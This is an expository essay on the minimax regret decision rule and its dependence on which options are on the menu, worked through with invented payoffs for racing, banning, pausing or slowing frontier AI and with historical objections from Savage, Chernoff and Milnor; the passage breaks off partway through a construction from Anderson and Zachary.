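# Menu dependence of minimax regret in choices about pausing, slowing or racing on AI

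## The minimax regret rule and a worked AI decision

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when the result depends on something unknown and nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the possibilities. The decision maker works out how far each option could fall short of the best available alternative, then chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the rule its usual form in 1951. Because the shortfall depends on which other options are available, adding or removing an option can change the choice, even if nobody would choose that option.

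The rule has an obvious use in the dispute over how fast to develop frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Governments and companies could continue at full speed, stop permanently, pause, or slow only some kinds of work. Experts disagree about the consequences of each option.

### Deciding without probabilities

The standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, adding up the results and taking the option with the highest total. For AI, the first difficulty is settling on the probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the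 world's people within five years. The estimate was 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid.

Those figures are medians, so they don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, attributes roughly half of the variance in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* shows how wide the disagreement can get. It reports a 2023 exercise in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics worked on the question for eight weeks. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The institute recruited them because they disagreed, so the gap is surely wider than in the field at large.

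Surveys also define catastrophe differently. In a study reported by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. The study defined "catastrophic" as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. Even a good estimate of the probability of catastrophe is only part of what is needed to decide whether to pause. One would also want to know how likely extra time is to make the technology safe, and how likely a pause is to hold.

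Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that there is no agreement on fundamental aspects of what may happen. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of British home heating, which might move largely to hydrogen or largely to electric heat pumps, depending on politics, technology and public taste. They see no reasonable way to put probabilities on those futures. They add that public bodies also like minimax regret because a clear-cut procedure protects them from the suspicion of favouritism. That reason carries over to AI fairly well, because a regulator who adopted 0.12% or 20% as the official figure would have taken a side before the analysis began.

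Treating possibilities as equally likely when we have no idea which is right can make a decision depend on an arbitrary number. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give the example of a robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs while delivering cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cake is broken and the client will not mind. If they are fifteen feet high, ten are broken and the client will mind. The robot can carry on, go back for new cakes, or stop and count. Counting has the highest expected payoff if both heights are equally likely, but carrying on is best at 51% for the lower stairs, and going back is best at 51% for the higher stairs. Having no idea which height is right is different from believing that the odds are even, and in this example the best choice changes when a probability based on no evidence shifts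 by one point.

### The running example

An *option* is a course of action the decision maker can take, also called an "act" in decision theory. A *menu* is the set of options compared in one decision. A *state* is a way the world might be, and the decision maker cannot control or yet tell which state is the actual one. Each option has a *payoff* in each state, which is a number measuring how good the result would be.

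Four options make up the example:

- Race: continue frontier AI development as fast as possible.
- Permanent ban: never build AI beyond a set level.
- Conditional pause: stop now and resume when stated safety conditions are met.
- Differential slowdown: continue, but slow dangerous capabilities relative to safety and defensive work.

The example has three states. In Easy, AI built now is safe. In Hard, AI built now is catastrophic, but more time would make it safe. In Backfire, a pause ends in a dangerous rush.

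The payoffs below are invented. No survey or model stands behind them, and their only job is to make the arithmetic visible.

| Option | Easy | Hard | Backfire | Equal-probability average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 90 | 63.3 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Conditional pause | 90 | 80 | 0 | 56.7 |
| Differential slowdown | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

Race does very well unless the world is Hard. A permanent ban avoids the disasters but gives up most of AI's potential benefits, so it scores a middling 40 in every state. The conditional pause causes a slight delay in Easy, does well in Hard, and ends in disaster in Backfire. Differential slowdown avoids disaster in every state but is never the best of the four options.

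A state is supposed to be outside the decision maker's control, so Backfire, though it sounds like a result of pausing, has to be treated as a fact about the world that holds whatever anyone does: *if* there were a pause, it would end in a rush. Racing in such a world never sets off the rush, so Race still scores 90 there. Anderson and Zachary also assume that the choice leaves the scenarios as they are, though they admit that real decisions can make some futures more likely than others.

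The two groups in the 2023 exercise could agree on every payoff in the table and still recommend different options because their forecasts differ. If, as a crude simplification, each group takes its own figure as the probability of Hard and assigns the rest to Easy, then at 0.12% Race has the highest expected payoff of the four options, about 99.9. At 20%, the conditional pause has the highest, 88, and Race falls to 80.

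If the three states are equally likely, differential slowdown has the highest average payoff, at 70. But the probability each state gets depends on how the possibilities are divided. If Hard is split into two states with the same payoffs, one where AI systems escape control and one where people misuse them, each of the four states gets a probability of one quarter. Race's average then falls from 63.3 to 47.5 and the conditional pause's rises from 56.7 to 62.5, so the conditional pause now ranks above Race even though there is no new information. Splitting a state this way doesn't affect minimax regret, because a duplicate column leaves each option's maximum regret unchanged.

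The rule still depends on which scenarios the table includes as columns. Without the Backfire column, for example, the conditional pause has no bad state. Anderson and Zachary warn that a planner who drops arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on a similarly arbitrary handful of scenarios.

### Race against a permanent ban

The smallest interesting menu has two options, here Race and Permanent ban. The *benchmark* in a state is the highest payoff that any option on the menu gives in that state. It is 100 in Easy (from Race), 40 in Hard (from the ban) and 90 in Backfire (from Race).

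*Regret* is the benchmark in a state minus the payoff of the chosen option in that state. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in state s, and M for the menu. Then

regret of a in s = (largest u(b, s) for any b in M) − u(a, s)

Regret is never negative, and the best option in a state has zero regret in that state. The term is a little misleading, since it doesn't refer to anyone's feelings. Savage preferred "loss" because he found "regret" too charged with emotion, and because the word suggests that the decision maker will eventually learn what they missed, which they may not.

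| Option | Easy | Hard | Backfire | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 − 100 = 0 | 40 − 0 = 40 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 40 |
| Permanent ban | 100 − 40 = 60 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 60 |

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret across states is smallest. Forty is less than 60, so it picks Race.

*Maximin*, the older and simpler rule, picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. Race's worst payoff is 0 and the ban's is 40, so maximin picks the ban. Minimax regret gives the opposite answer on the same six numbers, although both rules are cautious and neither uses probabilities.

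With only two options, each option's regret in a state is the amount, if any, by which the other beats it there. Minimax regret therefore selects the option with the larger maximum advantage over the other. Here that is Race, which beats the ban by 60 points in Easy, while the ban beats Race by at most 40 points, in Hard. Maximin gives no weight to Race's 60-point advantage.

The verdict depends on how bad one thinks a catastrophe is. Regret subtracts payoffs, so the step from 40 to 100 has to matter one and a half times as much as the step from 0 to 40. A reader who thinks that racing in a Hard world could end in human extinction may find that absurd. If racing in Hard were worth less than −20 and the other payoffs stayed the same, Race's largest regret would exceed 60 and the rule would pick the ban. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, grants that people can seldom write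 down their payoffs with much accuracy. Doing without probabilities doesn't make those payoffs any easier to estimate.

Savage let the decision maker randomise between options. A lottery with a 60% chance of Race and a 40% chance of the ban would lower the largest expected regret to 24, below that of either option alone. But a legislature is unlikely to settle AI policy by lottery, and without lotteries the comparison is between maximum regrets of 40 and 60.

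### Why regret and not the worst payoff

Savage developed the rule from the work of Abraham Wald, who had recast statistics as a theory of decisions and proposed choosing whatever makes the largest loss as small as possible. By "loss" Wald meant negative income, which makes his rule the same as maximin. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Savage separated his rule from maximin in a 1951 review of Wald's last book by defining loss as the difference between the most one could have earned in a state and what one did earn. He objected that the negative-income version was "ultra-pessimistic" and that nobody had ever offered a serious justification for it.

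He objected that a state that is bad whatever one does can determine the whole decision. His book gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. An owner who throws it away and buys a new one loses 1 in either case. An owner who uses it loses 10 if it is defective, because of the injury, and gains 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, the owner should throw it away, which seems reasonable. Now suppose the owner can first test the ladder for free and, for illustration, that the test is right nine times in ten. An owner who follows the test averages −1.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.8 if it is sound. Under maximin, the owner should still throw the ladder away, because −1 is better than −1.9. The same is true for any imperfect test, because the owner of a defective ladder loses at least 1 whatever the test shows, and relying on a test that can be wrong makes the average loss larger.

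Regret counts only the loss that a different choice could have avoided. The best possible result is −1 with a defective ladder and 1 with a sound one. Throwing the ladder away whatever the test shows has a largest regret of 2, which occurs when the ladder is sound. Following the test has a largest regret of 0.9, so minimax regret favors following the test, which is the sensible choice.

The same thing can happen in the AI table. If every Backfire world also contained a war that lowered payoffs by 500 whatever anyone did about AI, the payoff in those worlds would be −410 for Race and −460 for the ban. Maximin would then switch from the ban to Race, even though the war has no bearing on the choice. The regrets would not change, because the 500 comes off the benchmark as well as both payoffs.

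To measure how much this matters in general, Anderson and Zachary drew random costs for three decisions in two equally likely scenarios and compared the two rules. Choosing by the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, on a scale from 0 to 1, and choosing by the worst regret gave 0.329. An improvement of about 4% on randomly generated problems is mild support at best for minimax regret.

Savage also applied the rule to group decisions. He held that a single person always has some probabilities in mind, however vague, and so doesn't need minimax regret. But the members of a group that has to act together may hold different probabilities, and there may be no good reason to prefer one member's to another's. Each member's loss is how far the chosen option falls short, in that member's view, of the best one, and the rule makes the largest of these losses as small as possible. In the 1951 article,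 as Giocoli quotes it, Savage describes this as acting so that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". This use suits the AI dispute rather well, because forecasters at 0.12% and at 20% must live under one AI policy.

He regarded minimax regret as a rule of thumb and never claimed that it finds the best option. He thought it was most persuasive when the largest regret it leaves is small, because whoever follows it can then tell a critic that very little can go wrong. That defence is not available in the choice between Race and a permanent ban, where the option the rule picks can still fall 40 points short of the other on a scale of 100.

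## How an option that is not chosen can change the verdict

When the only options are Race and a permanent ban, minimax regret selects Race, because its largest regret is 40 and the ban's is 60. A legislature debating a ban would probably also hear from people who want a temporary stop, so suppose we add the conditional pause to the menu.

### Adding the conditional pause

The pause pays 90 in Easy, 80 in Hard and 0 in Backfire. Race still has the highest payoff in Easy (100) and in Backfire (90), so the benchmarks there do not change. In Hard, adding the pause raises the highest payoff from the ban's 40 to 80, so every other option's regret there rises by 40.

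| Option | Easy | Hard | Backfire | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 − 100 = 0 | 80 − 0 = 80 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 80 |
| Permanent ban | 100 − 40 = 60 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 60 |
| Conditional pause | 100 − 90 = 10 | 80 − 80 = 0 | 90 − 0 = 90 | 90 |

Minimax regret now picks the ban. The pause comes last because in Backfire it scores 0, where Race would have scored 90. Adding the pause has still moved the verdict from Race to the ban, even though the rule rejects the pause and the payoffs of Race and the ban are the same as before.

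The new benchmark adds 40 points to the regret of both Race and the ban in Hard. Race already had its largest regret in Hard, so its maximum doubles from 40 to 80. The ban's regret in Hard rises from 0 to 40, which is still below its regret of 60 in Easy, so its maximum stays at 60.

In practice, a new option can bring information. If rival governments offered to join a pause and accept inspections, the offer would be some evidence that a pause would not end in a rush, and it would be reasonable to reconsider racing. But in the table, the verdict changes even though the states are the same and nobody has learned which of them is more likely.

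### The same options in pairs

The reversal looks stranger when the three options are compared in pairs. Between Race and the ban, as already shown, Race has a maximum regret of 40 and the ban 60. Between the pause and the ban, the benchmarks are 90 in Easy, 80 in Hard and 40 in Backfire. The pause's only regret is 40, in Backfire, while the ban has regrets of 50 in Easy and 40 in Hard. Between Race and the pause, the benchmarks are 100, 80 and 90, the same as on the full menu.

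| Pair | Largest regrets | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|
| Race and Permanent ban | Race 40, ban 60 | Race |
| Conditional pause and Permanent ban | pause 40, ban 50 | Conditional pause |
| Race and Conditional pause | Race 80, pause 90 | Race |

The ban loses both of its pairwise comparisons and wins the three-way one. Race wins both of its comparisons and comes second.

There is no mistake in the arithmetic. An option's largest regret on a long menu is simply the largest of the regrets it has against each rival alone:

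| Option | Against Race | Against the ban | Against the pause | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | – | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Permanent ban | 60 | – | 50 | 60 |
| Conditional pause | 90 | 40 | – | 90 |

A pairwise comparison favours whichever of two options can fall less far behind the other. Race can fall 80 points behind the pause, but the pause can fall 90 behind Race, so Race wins that comparison. Beating the pause is not enough for Race to win on the full menu, because the ban can fall only 60 points behind one rival and 50 behind the other. The ban comes first because its largest possible shortfall is smaller than Race's.

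### Rules that keep the original order

Maximin ranks the ban above Race whether or not the pause is on the menu, because the ranking depends only on each option's worst payoff. Expected value ranks Race above the ban if the states are equally likely. Adding the pause doesn't change either option's expected payoff, whatever the probabilities, because that payoff is calculated only from those probabilities and the option's own row of the table.

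Ranking the options by average regret instead of maximum regret avoids the reversal. If the states are equally likely and the menu contains only Race and the ban, the average regrets are 13.3 for Race and 36.7 for the ban. Adding the pause raises both by 13.3, to 26.7 and 50, so the gap between them is unchanged. The reversal requires both using a benchmark that depends on the menu and ranking options only by their largest regret.

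Having some idea of the probabilities doesn't necessarily help. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, give an example with a player called Ida, who knows only that her opponent Joe will play "right" with a probability of at least 25%. She judges each action by the largest expected regret it could have, given that range. Her four actions have these payoffs:

| Action | Joe plays left | Joe plays right |
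|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 0 |
| m | 3 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 2 |

With all four options available, u, m and c tie, each with a largest expected regret of 3. If u is removed, the benchmark for "left" drops from 5 to 3. The largest expected regret for m is still 3, because m's worst case is Joe playing right, but for c it falls to 1.5, so c becomes the only choice. Ida is no longer indifferent between m and c, although nothing about m, c or Joe has changed. Galeazzi and Marti point out that this cannot happen under maxmin expected utility, where she chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff over the same range of probabilities is highest.

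### Independence and contraction

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the choice between two options not depend on whether a third is available. A rule that ranks *a* above *b* on one menu must therefore do so on every menu that contains both. Minimax regret violates IIA when the pause is added to a menu of Race and the ban. Race ranks above the ban at first, with a maximum regret of 40 against 60, but adding the pause raises Race's maximum regret to 80 and leaves the ban's at 60. Adding Race to a menu of the pause and the ban also reverses their ranking. The pause's maximum regret rises from 40 to 90, while the ban's rises from 50 to 60.

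A related condition applies only to winners, so one can check it without knowing how a rule ranks the losers. Write C(M) for the set of options that a rule picks from menu M. The *contraction property*, which the economist Amartya Sen stated in 1970 as condition alpha, is:

if A is part of B, and x is in both A and C(B), then x is in C(A)

The contraction property requires the winner on a large menu to win on any smaller menu that includes it, just as the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her class. Minimax regret violates this property when the pause is removed from the three-option menu, because the ban wins on the full menu but loses to Race on the smaller one. Removing Race instead also violates the property, because the ban then loses to the pause.

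*Theory Choice_Functions*, a library of computer-checked definitions and proofs, states the contraction property the other way round, requiring an option that loses on one menu to lose on any larger menu too. It also calls this condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives" and "Chernoff". These names can be confusing, but the difference in usage hardly matters for minimax regret, because the AI example breaks the condition in either sense.

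A rule that breaks the contraction property cannot be based on a fixed ranking of the options, because someone with a fixed ranking takes the highest option available, and removing a lower one makes no difference. Galeazzi and Marti conclude that no preference ordering can represent regret minimisation, so theorists describe it with a function from menus to choices, like C above. The claim that "minimax regret favours racing over a ban" is therefore incomplete without a list of the other options considered.

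Whether this menu dependence makes minimax regret irrational is a separate question. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values.

### Chernoff's objection and Milnor's requirements

The statistician Herman Chernoff published the objection in 1954, in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions*, as one of three complaints about minimax regret. The first was that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret, which would make a drop from 5 to 3 as regrettable as a drop from 11 to 9. The second was that a tiny advantage in one state could outweigh a considerable advantage in another. The third, which he called very serious, was that the rule might pick the third of four strategies, then switch to the second if the fourth became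 unavailable. He thought an undesirable strategy should have no influence on the choice among the rest. In the AI example, the rule likewise picks the ban when the pause is available and Race when it isn't.

Chernoff turned the complaint into a postulate. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance*, by the economist Eric Maskin, shows that this postulate is equivalent to two conditions. The first is the contraction property. The second is that when a menu grows, an option that used to win can stop winning only if one of the new options wins. The AI example violates both. Adding the pause makes the ban go from losing to winning, which violates the first condition. Race also stops winning even though the pause, the only new option, loses, which violates the second.

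Chernoff's ideas were circulating before 1954. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the axioms that the economist Leonid Hurwicz used in 1951 to a discussion paper Chernoff wrote for the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. Chernoff listed the properties that an objective scientist should want in a decision rule and found that no rule had them all. If he dropped one requirement, the only rule left was to treat every state as equally likely. He took this to mean that there could be no objective way of doing science. He later recalled that he held his results back for a few years, hoping that time would resolve the problem.

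In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 research memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician John Milnor compared rules for decisions in which the only opponent is an indifferent world. In the version published in 1954, he set out ten requirements and checked the best-known rules against them. Minimax regret meets nine. It fails the requirement he called row adjunction, which says that adding an option must not change the ranking of the existing ones.

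The other rules also fail some of Milnor's requirements. Maximin fails the requirement that adding the same amount to every payoff in a state should change nothing, as the war in Backfire showed earlier in the AI example. Treating all states as equally likely fails the requirement that duplicating a state should change nothing, as splitting Hard into two states showed.

| Change to the table | Minimax regret | Maximin | Equal probabilities |
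|---|---|---|---|
| Add an option | Order can change | Order stays | Order stays |
| Add the same amount to every payoff in one state | Order stays | Order can change | Order stays |
| Duplicate a state | Order stays | Order stays | Order can change |

This somewhat weakens Chernoff's complaint. A critic who gives up minimax regret because of the pause and moves to maximin has to accept that an unrelated war can decide AI policy. One who moves to equal probabilities has to accept that the answer depends on how finely somebody divided the possibilities. Which of these problems is worst seems to me a matter of judgement, and Milnor's requirements don't settle it.

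Later theorists kept minimax regret and weakened the requirement of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which describes the failure of IIA as well known, uses a weaker axiom from the economist Jörg Stoye. It requires the verdict to stay the same only when the added options are not strictly best in any state. The conditional pause is strictly best in Hard, so adding it can change the verdict without violating Stoye's axiom.

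### Why regret and independence together require probabilities

Anderson and Zachary prove that a rule based on regrets can keep rejected options from affecting its verdict only if it amounts to using probabilities. This applies to milder rules than minimax regret, such as one that averages each option's two largest regrets and picks the option with the lowest average.

Their Lemma 2 assumes at least three options and a finite number of scenarios. It uses costs instead of payoffs, so the benchmark in each scenario is the lowest cost. The rule gives each option a score calculated from its regrets and picks the option with the lowest score. The score has to be continuous, meaning that it never jumps when a regret changes slightly, and a larger regret must never lower it. The last assumption is a version of IIA, under which changing the costs of a third option cannot reverse the rule's ranking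 of *x* and *x′*. The lemma is that any rule meeting these conditions is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

This version of IIA is about revising an option that is already on the menu, which may be the more common case in policy work. Suppose the pause had been on the menu from the start, but analysts had given it a payoff of only 40 in Hard because they doubted that anyone would use the extra time well. The largest regrets would have been 40 for Race, 60 for the ban and 90 for the pause, so the rule would have picked Race. If better research then raised the pause's payoff in Hard to 80, the rule would switch from Race to the permanent ban, even though the pause would still rank last.

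The proof begins by adding a third option whose cost in one scenario is lower than every other cost there. This lowers the benchmark, so the regrets of *x* and *x′* in that scenario rise by the same amount. Under IIA, their order must not change. Repeating this for each scenario shows that adding any list of amounts, one per scenario, to the regrets of both options cannot change which has the lower score or break a tie.

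Suppose that two lists of regrets, R and R + a, have the same score. The list halfway between them, R + a/2, must also have that score. If it scored lower than R, adding a/2 to both lists would preserve their order, so R + a would score lower than R + a/2 and therefore lower than R, which contradicts the tie. A higher score leads to a contradiction in the same way. The same reasoning applies to thirds, quarters and every other fraction, and continuity extends it to every point between R and R + a. Lists of regrets with equal scores therefore lie along straight lines or flat planes. These are all parallel, because adding the same amounts to any two lists preserves ties.

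A score with this shape can depend only on a weighted sum of the regrets, p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + pₛRₛ, where s is the number of scenarios. No weight can be negative, since a larger regret never improves the score, and if we rescale the weights to add up to 1, they behave like probabilities. The rule then minimises expected regret, which is expected cost minus the expected benchmark. The benchmark is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected regret also has the lowest expected cost.

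The first step of this argument fails for minimax regret. Before the pause is added, Race's regrets are 0, 40 and 0, and the ban's are 60, 0 and 50. Adding the pause raises the middle number, the regret under Hard, by 40 for both options. A weighted sum of regrets would rise by 40 times the weight on Hard for both. But the maximum regret rises from 40 to 80 for Race and stays at 60 for the ban.

The lemma covers only rules based on regret. Maximin satisfies IIA without probabilities, but it uses payoffs, so the irrelevant war can still affect its verdict. Anderson and Zachary extend the lemma to rules that compare each option with the average cost on the menu instead of the lowest, but they could not prove it for the median. The lemma also provides no way to choose the probabilities, so someone who wants to keep regrets and satisfy IIA still has to decide which of the disagreeing forecasters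 to believe.

### A choice that no probabilities support

Minimax regret's choice of the ban from the three-option menu is also odd because no assignment of probabilities would give the ban the highest expected payoff. The ban always averages 40. If Hard is more likely than not, the pause averages more than 40, because it scores 80 in Hard. Otherwise, Race averages at least 45, because it scores 90 or more in the other two states. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three options and three scenarios, in which minimax regret picks an option that would not minimise expected cost under any assignment of probabilities.

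That is awkward for Savage's use of the rule in group decisions. The ban may be a tolerable compromise between a member who is sure of Easy and another who is sure of Hard. But any member who maximises expected payoff would prefer at least one of Race and the pause to the ban, whatever they believe about the three states.

The oddity depends on ruling out lotteries. A lottery with about a 53% chance of Race and a 47% chance of the pause has a largest expected regret of about 42, below the ban's 60. A decision maker willing to randomise would therefore never choose the ban from this menu.

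### Pairwise choices that form a cycle

The reversal happens when a third option changes the benchmark, so the decision maker could try comparing the options two at a time and choosing whichever one wins all its comparisons. This gives a sensible answer in the AI example. Race beats the pause and the ban, and the pause beats the ban, so the decision maker chooses Race.

Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options, *x*, *y* and *z*, and three scenarios, in which the method fails to give any answer. When only two options are available, minimax regret picks *y* over *x*, *z* over *y*, and *x* over *z*, so no option wins both of its comparisons.

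A simple set of invented costs has the same pattern. Lower numbers are better.

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 0 | 3 |

When the choice is between *x* and *y*, the largest regret is 3 for *x* (in scenario A) and 2 for *y* (in scenario C). Minimax regret compares only these largest regrets, so it selects *y*, even though *x* does better in two of the three scenarios. The other two pairwise comparisons have the same numbers in different columns. When all three options are on the menu, each has a largest regret of 3, so they tie.

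If a committee voted on these options in pairs and every member followed minimax regret, the result would depend on the order of the votes, so whoever set the agenda could secure any of the three. If the first vote were between *x* and *y*, *y* would win and then lose to *z*. Starting with *y* against *z* would lead to *x*, and starting with *x* against *z* would lead to *y*.

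## Which added options can move the verdict

Adding the conditional pause to a menu of Race and the ban switched the verdict from Race to the ban. Many other additions could not have done that, and there is an easy way to tell them apart. A new option can change the regrets of the existing ones only by raising a benchmark. It raises a benchmark only if it is *strictly best* in some state, meaning that it pays more there than every option already on the menu. If B(s) is the old benchmark in state s and z is the new option, then

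rise in each existing option's regret in s = the larger of 0 and u(z, s) − B(s)

When a new option raises the benchmark in a state, every existing option's regret there rises by the same amount, so anyone who knows the old benchmarks can check a proposed option against them without looking at the rest of the table. The pause was strictly best only in Hard, so it raised only that benchmark.

An added option that is not strictly best in any state of the world can still be chosen, because its largest regret may be smaller than that of any other option. If it isn't chosen, the decision maker picks the same option they would have picked without it.

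### The independence that remains

Stoye's weaker replacement for IIA makes this test an axiom, called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives (INA). *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* states it for choices from menus. Let M be the old menu, N the set of added options and C(M) the set of options picked from M. Then:

if in every state some option in M is among the best in M and N combined, the options from M that win on the combined menu are either exactly C(M) or none at all

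"None at all" covers the case in which only new options are chosen. Halpern and Leung use a version about rankings, under which adding such options also preserves the order of the old options that aren't chosen. Minimax regret satisfies both versions because the additions don't change the benchmarks, so the regrets of the old options stay the same.

The clearest case is a *dominated* option, one that does worse than some single rival in every state. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) gives the example of someone with a $10 bill who can buy one $10 lottery ticket or two $5 tickets. Learning that they could also burn the bill should not change which they buy. INA also covers options that are not strictly best in any state, even if no single rival beats them in every state. Differential slowdown will be an example.

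INA is one of two parts of IIA that Stoye's 2011 axioms keep. The other concerns options with the same payoff in every state. The original ban yields 40 in every state. If someone proposes a stricter ban that always yields 30, the original's regret is 10 points lower in every state, however high the benchmarks are, so no third option can reverse the order of the two bans.

According to Anderson and Zachary, Stoye gives eight axioms that together leave minimax regret as the only possible rule. Several of the others are easy to put in words:

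- Monotonicity: if the rule picks x, and y pays at least as much as x in every state, the rule must pick y too.
- Independence: if a coin toss might cancel the whole decision in favour of one fixed fallback, that possibility should not change the choice. It shrinks all regrets in the same proportion.
- Symmetry: swapping the labels of two states should not change the choice, because no state counts as likelier than another.

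Even without full IIA, therefore, only some added options can change the rule's verdict. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of IIA to detect ambiguity, where the decision maker has no single set of probabilities. This fits the previous section's result that a regret-based rule can satisfy IIA only by behaving as if it used probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* applies the same connection in the other direction. It imposes IIA on options whose payoffs depend only on some data. With the usual supporting axioms, this gives the decision maker definite probabilities for the data, though not necessarily for the deeper facts behind the data.

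### Differential slowdown as an addition

On a menu of Race, the ban and the pause, the best payoffs are 100 in Easy, 80 in Hard and 90 in Backfire. Differential slowdown yields 90, 50 and 70, so it is best in no state, and adding it doesn't change the other options' regrets. Its own regrets are 10, 30 and 20. Minimax regret selects it because its largest regret, 30, is lower than any other option's largest regret.

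If the menu contains only Race and the ban, the Hard benchmark is 40. Adding the slowdown raises it to 50, which increases Race's largest regret from 40 to 50. The ban's regret in Hard rises from 0 to 10, but its maximum is still 60, in Easy. The slowdown's regrets are 10, 0 and 20, so it wins with the smallest maximum regret, 20.

| Largest regret | Race, ban, pause | With slowdown added | Race, ban | With slowdown added |
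|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Permanent ban | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Conditional pause | 90 | 90 | – | – |
| Differential slowdown | – | 30 | – | 20 |

Adding either the slowdown or the pause to a menu of Race and the ban raises the Hard benchmark. The pause raises it enough to put Race behind the ban, but then loses, while the slowdown raises it by only 10 and wins. If the slowdown paid 75 in Hard, Race would fall behind the ban, with a largest regret of 75 against the ban's 60, but their order would not matter in practice because the slowdown would still win.

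It is not a problem if a new option wins, since people adopt better proposals all the time. The problem is that a new option can lose and still change which of the original options wins. This can happen when it is outstanding in one state but very poor in another.

The slowdown also wins every menu that combines it with one or more of the other three options. For example, adding the pause to Race, the ban and the slowdown raises the slowdown's largest regret from 20 to 30, but the ban has the next lowest, at 60. Because the slowdown never falls far behind the best option, changing the verdict now takes a more extreme addition than the pause. These payoffs are invented, so they are not evidence of how well a real slowdown would do.

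### A Crash programme

Suppose somebody proposes a *Crash programme*, an all-out effort to build the most powerful AI possible without precautions. Its payoff is v in Easy and 0 in Hard and Backfire. Its promoters say v is very large because, if AI built now is safe, every precaution is a waste of time.

Here are the regrets on the five-option menu if v is 180:

| Option | Easy | Hard | Backfire | Largest regret |
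|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 180 − 100 = 80 | 80 − 0 = 80 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 80 |
| Permanent ban | 180 − 40 = 140 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 140 |
| Conditional pause | 180 − 90 = 90 | 80 − 80 = 0 | 90 − 0 = 90 | 90 |
| Differential slowdown | 180 − 90 = 90 | 80 − 50 = 30 | 90 − 70 = 20 | 90 |
| Crash programme | 180 − 180 = 0 | 80 − 0 = 80 | 90 − 0 = 90 | 90 |

Minimax regret does not select the Crash programme, but adding it to the menu changes the choice from the slowdown to Race. Race scores only 10 points more than the slowdown in Easy, while the slowdown scores 50 more than Race in Hard. Before the Crash programme was added, the slowdown ranked first because of its advantage in Hard. Now the slowdown's largest regret is in Easy, and its 10-point disadvantage there puts it behind Race.

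When v is at most 100, the Crash programme is not strictly best in any state, so it doesn't change the other options' regrets. Between 100 and 120, it raises the Easy benchmark, but the slowdown's largest regret is still its 30 in Hard. From 120, the slowdown's largest regret is its regret in Easy, v − 90, which reaches Race's largest regret of 80 when v is 170. Race then wins until v reaches 190, when its regret in Easy, v − 100, equals the Crash programme's largest regret of 90. Above 190, the Crash programme wins.

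| v | Race | Ban | Pause | Slowdown | Crash programme | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 90 | Differential slowdown |
| 150 | 80 | 110 | 90 | 60 | 90 | Differential slowdown |
| 180 | 80 | 140 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Race |
| 200 | 100 | 160 | 110 | 110 | 90 | Crash programme |

Race ties with the slowdown at exactly 170 and with the Crash programme at exactly 190. To disturb the verdict, a new option must therefore be strictly best in at least one state and also raise the benchmark enough to affect the current winner.

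A large v can also change the choice under a rule that compares average payoffs. If the three states are equally likely, the slowdown averages 70 and the Crash programme averages v/3, which is more than 70 once v passes 210. An inflated v can therefore lead this rule to choose the Crash programme, but never Race. Maximin chooses the slowdown, whose worst payoff is 50, however large v is.

### Making a chosen option win

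Anderson and Zachary prove a general result, their Lemma 1, of which the Crash programme is an instance. If an option is the only best one in some state, then somebody can design an addition that makes it the minimax regret choice. They work with costs, but the recipe is easy to restate in payoffs. Call the favoured option y and the state where it is uniquely best k. Let m be the lowest payoff anywhere in the table and b the lowest of the benchmarks. The new option z pays

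- m in every state except k
- y's payoff in k, plus b − m, in state k.

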